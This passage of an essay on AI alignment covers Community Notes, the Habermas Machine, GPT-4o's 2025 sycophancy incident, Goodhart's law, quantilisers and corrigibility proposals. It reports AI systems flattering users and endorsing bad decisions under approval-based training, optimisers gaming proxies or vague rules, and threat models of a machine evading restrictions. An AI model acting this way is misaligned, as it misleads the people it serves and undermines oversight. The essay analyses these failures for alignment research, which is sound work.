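The formula is also very crude. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X describes each person's viewpoint with a single number to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones). That risk is considerable when data are scarce, and in the early data that *Birdwatch* (2022) used, the average note had just ten ratings. In the town, one number might separate traders from residents and leave the ferry families in the middle. A note could then please both traders and residents but still infuriate the ferry families.

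Even so, the notes it selects reduce the spread of posts. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes in 2023. They compared each of the 6,757 posts that got a note with a combination of posts without notes that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, a note cut further reposts by 46.1 per cent and further views by 13.5 per cent.

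Community Notes reduced reposts over a post's whole life by only 11.6 per cent, because about three-quarters of reposts had already happened when the note appeared. This delay may also explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant effect on retweets or likes when X expanded the programme. The study compared total engagement before and after the expansion, so it could easily miss an effect that begins late in a post's life.

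### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes can only choose among existing notes. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI that writes the options itself. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five.

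Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The machine then used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. People ranked these statements, criticised the winner, and then ranked a new set that took account of their criticisms.

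Arrow's theorem raises the worry that a machine could change the winner by adding losing options. The voting rule partly addresses this. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, so the machine can't defeat a statement by producing ten others like it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for using rankings instead of scores, which is that people could gain influence over scores by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a statement.

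To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offered them a bonus for every statement their group liked best. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. People also preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two-thirds of the time.

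Opinions also shifted, leaving groups less evenly split. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. Opinions usually moved towards the majority, although the revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group, 36 per cent for an average minority of 29 per cent.

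Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After discussion, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinion on Brexit didn't move. The researchers checked whether the machine had swayed people by writing slanted statements, and found no evidence that it had. But the machine can't check facts, so if a group is misinformed, the statement it gets may be well written but wrong.

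*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from a critic, Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. Consensus can also leave a practical decision unsettled. Everyone in the town might endorse a statement that the council should weigh jobs against traffic and treat the ferry families fairly, but the council would still not know which bridge to build. Agreement on a statement is useful for starting a negotiation, but it may not amount to a collective preference between the options.

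### Consulting whole towns

Governments have begun to use related tools for real decisions. Bowling Green, Kentucky, gathered the views of 8,000 residents for a 25-year growth plan, and Google now offers other local governments the kind of AI used there, according to PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026). Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) includes a 2024 consultation in Finland, in which more than 18,000 people took part through the platform Polis.

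A trial in the London borough of Camden alternates between consulting the public and a smaller group of residents. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes how over 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they needed care. Then 41 of them, picked at random to reflect the borough's population, discussed care in three online sessions. The organisers put the resulting ideas to the wider public before the small group reached its conclusions. This feedback is deliberate, and residents can see what the group made of their answers and object.

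These projects show that AI can help a council hear from thousands of people, but not that the councils made better decisions. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* points out that summarising also involves choices, and whatever a summary omits may never reach the people in charge. If 7,900 people mention parking and 100 mention the only bus to the hospital, a short summary could easily leave out the bus.

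### Training a chatbot on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what happened.

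OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a ferryman tells the chatbot he'll spend his savings on a bigger boat just before the bridge opens. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval makes up 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6. The ferryman's thumbs-up is sincere, but he gives it before he has tried to pay for the boat. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),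 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update. A larger trial might not have helped, since it would have measured the same approval more precisely.

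Community Notes works with only one number for each person's viewpoint, so a crude summary of opinion can be useful, at least for a narrow question. Twitter's feed and GPT-4o went wrong because each was optimized for a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, that its own output could affect. An angry post can hold a reader's attention without her wanting more like it, and flattery can win a thumbs-up for bad advice. Community Notes affects people too, but X fits its formula to ratings that people have already given, and changing how they rate the next note would not improve that fit.

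The Habermas Machine falls somewhere between gathering preferences and shaping them. Its designers trained it to write statements that people would endorse, and people's opinions shifted while they used it. Sessions lasted about an hour, and participants could criticise the first winning statement on each question and voted on the results themselves. If a town used such a machine for years, and its designers kept training it on the residents' endorsements, it might learn to describe the residents better or to make them easier to satisfy, and the endorsement figures would rise in either case.

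## When an approximation is good enough

None of these difficulties would matter much if a machine working for humanity needed only a rough idea of what people want. A rough idea is usually enough for buying a friend a present, when the buyer is choosing among a few things in a shop. But a powerful machine might compare millions of plans, and the more plans it compares, the more its mistakes affect which one it picks.

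### Picking the highest score

Suppose the town council has a machine that scores plans for the river. The plans' true values average 50 and typically differ from that by 6 points (the standard deviation). The machine's scores are typically off by 8 points, at random, and are as likely to be too high as too low. The council adopts the plan with the highest score.

| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan |
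|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 53 | 55 |
| 10 | 65 | 56 | 59 |
| 100 | 75 | 59 | 65 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 68 | 79 |

These averages assume that values and errors follow a bell curve. The first three rows use Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), and the last uses a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

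The winner falls short of its score by about 5 points with three plans and by 31 with a million. The machine's scores are right on average, but a plan whose score is too high is more likely to win. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their 2007 correction to the paper shows, for a choice among three options, that the effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. If all three are equally good, the winner falls short by 0.85 of the typical error. If their true values are three typical errors apart, it falls short by only 0.07 of the typical error, and the best option wins 98 per cent of the time.

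In the town, the disappointment does no harm as long as nobody believes the score of 99. The winner's true value still rises from 53 to 68 as the search gets wider. The council can also correct the scores with Smith and Winkler's method, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains. The method pulls each score back towards what you'd have expected before the analysis, and pulls harder when the score is less reliable. Suppose an ordinary footbridge scores 62 with a typical error of 3, and a floating village scores 78 with a typical error of 12. The corrected scores are about 60 and 56, so the footbridge wins.

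To make this correction, the machine has to know how much plans really vary and how wrong its scores tend to be. One reader of the essay expected a superintelligence to find this as hard as people do, because the world will always be more complicated than any mind's model of it.

### When a few errors are enormous

Errors that follow a bell curve are almost never more than five or six times their typical size, but a model of what people want might occasionally be wrong by much more. Suppose the model measures contentment by how little people complain, and one plan in 10,000 would drive the complainers out of town. Such a plan scores 120 but is really worth 10. A council that compares ten plans has about one chance in 1,000 of coming across one. A machine that compares a million will find about 100 of them and choose one. A scoring model that is safe to use in a small search can therefore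 be ruinous in a large one.

This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out when the law is mild and when it is severe. It treats the measure as the true goal plus an error, and calculates how the goal changes as you select from a smaller and smaller top share of the scores. If the error is unrelated to the goal, the result depends mostly on how common extreme values are. A *power law* produces far more of them than a bell curve.

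| The goal | The errors | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The true value keeps rising |
| Has a maximum | Large ones fairly rare (exponential) | The true value levels off |
| Has a maximum | Power law | The true value rises, then falls back to average |
| Power law | Power law, but with fewer extremes than the goal | The measure becomes an excellent guide |

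In the third case, a plan with an extremely high score almost certainly got it through an extremely large error, so picking that plan is no better than picking one at random. The outcome is worse if the largest errors occur for the worst plans, as they do when a plan empties the town of critics. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the true value can then fall without limit, even if the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation for good and bad plans.

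They also offer a rough guide for the third case. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, you can safely select about the top half of the options, but no fewer. With 0.99, you can select the top 14 per cent, and with 0.99995, the top 1 per cent. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best digital twins reached 0.59, though for survey answers rather than plans. The guide is too strict for some other cases. In an example where the goal also followed a power law, the harm began only when they selected about one option in four million.

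Feedback makes large errors more likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users drift towards whatever it shows them. They chose among 100,000 versions of the recommender with a test that used the correct figures for the users' original tastes but too low a figure for how easily the users drifted. The test's scores correlated at 0.8 with the users' real satisfaction, but the version that scored highest gave users a satisfaction of 986, when the best available would have given them 56,539. The simulation is very simple, but it shows that one wrong number about people's reactions can ruin the result even when everything else in the model is correct.

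*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the same division into benign, weak and strong forms of the law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal. In one case where they are related, the true value falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, the opposite of what you'd expect from the table. Whether an approximation is good enough therefore depends on the pattern of its largest errors, which nobody has measured for a model of what humanity wants.

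### What the objective leaves out

A model can also be wrong because it omits something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a machine whose objective covers only some of the things people value. In their example, the value of a social media feed is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, variety and community wellbeing. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The designers find wellbeing and variety hard to measure, so they tell the machine to maximise revenue and engagement.

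Suppose the feed starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for variety and wellbeing, a total of 18.8. As the machine shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. But the machine's own score is still rising, so it continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

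Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an objective omits something people value, the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions, whatever else the objective includes. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for people on balance. The second is that something missing from the objective can fall disastrously low. If a plan for the bridge ignores the view, the town can lose only the view, but ignoring the drinking water could lead to a far greater loss.

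The NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) questions how far the result applies to real systems. Firms pursue incomplete objectives all the time, and a bakery that cares only about profit doesn't destroy its town, partly because it has competitors and has to obey the law. The theorem describes what happens if a machine keeps optimizing to the end. It doesn't show how soon the harm starts, and the feed improved for quite a while before that happened.

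In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the most extreme version of the claim, that a machine that pursued almost any goal far enough would wipe out humanity. They take no position on whether this is true, but point out that nobody should test it by experiment. A useful theoretical model, they argue, would have to include a world the machine can take apart for resources, and ways for it to get round restrictions, such as getting people to act for it. Such a model may be too complicated for anyone to analyse.

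Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the machine leave everything outside its objective unchanged, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. This is safe but can be useless. With variety and wellbeing fixed at 6.4, the machine can't improve the feed, because there is no spare attention to use. It is also hard to tell a machine to preserve things that nobody has listed.

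The other remedy is to ask people again as things change. At each review, they give the machine a new objective, which is to improve whatever they'd currently gain most from improving. In the feed, they'd start with revenue and engagement and change the instructions when all four qualities reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. In each round, the machine trades only between what people currently care about most and what they care about least, leaves everything else alone, and eventually reaches the best possible state.

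That is encouraging, but it assumes that people's values don't change between reviews. Bob, whom the AI turned into a believer in conspiracy theories, would have approved of its work at every review after the first video. Reviews also come too late for anything that people can't undo.

### Choosing more cautiously

A machine can allow for errors in its scores by subtracting a penalty from each one. The penalty could grow with the uncertainty about that plan and with the number of plans compared. Among 40 plans, the largest overestimate is typically about twice the usual error, and among a million it is about five times. So the machine might subtract twice each plan's typical error in the smaller search and five times in the larger one. The footbridge then scores 56 to the floating village's 54 in the smaller search, and 47 to 18 in the larger one.

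The penalty will make the machine reject most plans unlike anything people have tried, and some of those may be the best. It also works only where the machine detects its own uncertainty. If the machine assigns a high probability to fewer complaints meaning happier people, it will barely penalise a plan that drives out the complainers. A critic of this approach was happy for a machine to search through 20 local childminders, but not through every possible arrangement of matter in a two-metre cube, many of which would be bad in ways that nobody understands.

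Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* takes the plans that people might ordinarily propose, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 10 per cent, instead of searching for the best plan. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, where Taylor worked, explains the motive with the example of a machine that is told to make money on the stock market and might crash the market in the process. Picking from the top 10 per cent makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it was before. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 would drive out the complainers, the chance of picking such a plan is at most one in 1,000.

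Leaving those rare plans aside, the average true value of a plan from the top 10 per cent is about 56, and from the top 1 per cent about 60. That is better than the 50 you'd get by picking blindly, but well below the 68 you'd get by searching a million plans if nothing went wrong. As *When to use quantilization* explains, if you limit how much more likely the machine can make any plan than blind picking would, no other method gets a higher expected score.

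A quantiliser depends on ordinary plans being reasonably safe. If one in 50 would flood the riverbank, picking from the top 10 per cent could raise that risk as much as tenfold, to one in five. This limit weakens with repetition. If the machine makes ten decisions in a row, each from the top 10 per cent, a particular combination could become ten billion times as likely as it would be among ordinary choices. To prevent this, the machine has to apply the tenfold limit to the whole sequence, and then it can improve each decision only slightly.

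Caution can lead to deaths as well as inconvenience. If a machine could prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths each year, holding it back for a year while people checked its plans would mean six million deaths it could have prevented. The delay might still be right if the alternative were a small risk to everyone alive. But that depends on how much people would give up to avoid the worst outcomes, and they disagree about that too. Someone has to choose between the top 10 per cent and the top 1 per cent, and that is partly a question of what humanity wants.

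### A few fixed protections

A machine can work with a rougher model of people if they ask less of it. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might only set new background rules for human life and leave the rest to people. In a later proposal, engineers would write a formal property that every plan must have, and people would check it line by line, as programmers review one another's code. The property would guarantee that some of the worst things stayed rare and that everyone had enough for at least their previous standard of living, without describing a good world. Laws have similarly prevented a great deal of harm among people who never agreed on the ideal society.

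An approximation is probably best used for clear cases. A machine needs very little information about people to predict that they don't want to starve, and an error of a few points in its scores won't change that prediction.

Nayebi, who proved that agreement on "all human values" is intractable in the worst case, recommends a small set of protections that concern human control. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, he gives the machine five objectives in strict order:

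1. Wait for people's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid effects that it can't reverse.
5. Do the task.

He keeps them separate because he proved that no single unrestricted score can guarantee them all. With one score, enough progress on the task could make up for disabling the switch.

One commenter doubted that strict priorities would work, because a machine can never be certain that it has met its first objective. It might spend all its effort on becoming slightly more certain and never reach the task. Nayebi replied that the first four objectives are simple checks on the machine's next step, such as whether somebody has approved it, and don't require forecasts. The commenter accepted this, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that was short-sighted about some things and not others.

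Protections also need interpreting. Suppose the road bridge puts a ferry family out of work and the council pays them a pension equal to their old earnings. They have still lost the river, their customers and the trade they meant to teach their children. Whether they have kept their "previous standard of living" depends on whether that phrase covers more than income. A human judge could ask what the rule was for. A machine that searched a million plans for the highest score within the rules would tend to find plans that exploited vague wording, for the same reason that it found the plan that drove out the complainers.

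Guaranteeing everyone their previous standard of living also favors some people over others. It protects a landlord's five houses as well as a tenant's one room, and the tenant may reasonably feel that she should have been consulted about that choice.

### Predicting what people would decide

In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed *indirect normativity*, a way to specify a complicated answer for a machine without writing the answer down. He imagined a person in a safe, isolated place with unlimited time and computing power. She can study, run simulations, create copies of herself to argue with, and call on simulated communities for help. Finally, she writes down how good each possible outcome would be. The definition of this process is precise enough to be mathematical, and the machine's objective is to bring about outcomes she would rate highly.

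The machine only has to estimate the result of the process, so no one has to run it. In the same way, you can be sure that a chess champion would beat you without knowing any of the moves. The machine could be very confident that she'd object to killing everyone, and much less sure what she'd say about the bridge. It would also have a reason to find out more, since a better estimate would help it do better.

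This lets the machine start with a rough idea and improve it, but people lose the ability to check the answer. If the machine reports that the woman would, after a million years of thought, favour something that looks monstrous, they have no way to tell whether it has made a discovery or has a bug. Its predictions will also contain errors, so a machine that compares a million plans by their predicted verdicts will tend to choose one whose verdict it has overestimated.

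Somebody must also choose the woman, the room and the instructions. A person who spends centuries with only copies of herself might end up with views that neither she nor anyone else would endorse today. Christiano's process could include thousands of people instead of one, but then someone would again have to decide whom to include and how to combine their answers.

### Norms in place of preferences

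Perhaps machines shouldn't try to satisfy humanity's preferences, even approximately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often on the spot, so adding up the preferences they report can miss what they value. They want many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role, instead of one powerful AI that serves the wishes of all humanity. Everyone with a stake in a role would negotiate its standards.

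People then have to agree on much less. In the riverside town, a machine that translates at public meetings should translate accurately, and a machine that takes ferry bookings should treat customers alike. A trader and a ferryman who will never agree about the bridge can agree on both standards. Neither machine needs a ranking of possible futures, and an error in the translator's standards would do limited damage because it only translates. For a general assistant, which has no single task, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant as the standard.

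The approach works best for roles that people already understand. People have long experience with translators but none with superintelligences that could redesign a town. They would also need a rule for failed negotiations. If the town kept things as they were whenever talks broke down, the ferry families could get their way by refusing to agree to anything.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject adding up preferences, but they don't trust negotiation either, because people who accept bribery might negotiate standards that allow it. They note that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. An AI that faithfully represented such views would help preserve them.

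One proposal would hold every AI to a fixed minimum standard. The AI must be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it can adapt to local customs and to the many disagreements in which neither side is plainly wrong. The standard has to include honesty because an AI optimized only for results would learn to lie to people for their own good. For instance, patients who are too optimistic about a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, so overstating its benefits could improve results.

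Kazeev and Phan respond to the objection that this floor is itself a product of Western culture. They grant that their defence of it comes from a tradition, but argue that each part has a test outside anyone's preferences. You can check a statement's accuracy against the facts, and its honesty against what the speaker believes. They add that coherent extrapolated volition already relies on accuracy and competence, which people can check today, unlike extrapolated wishes.

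This reply works well for accuracy and honesty but less well for competence, because a plan that succeeds by one person's standard may fail by another's. Kazeev and Phan let the user set the goal. The floor would stop the council's machine from inventing a traffic survey or helping a builder bribe an official. But the town could honestly and lawfully build a road bridge, a footbridge or no bridge at all, so the floor wouldn't help it choose between them.
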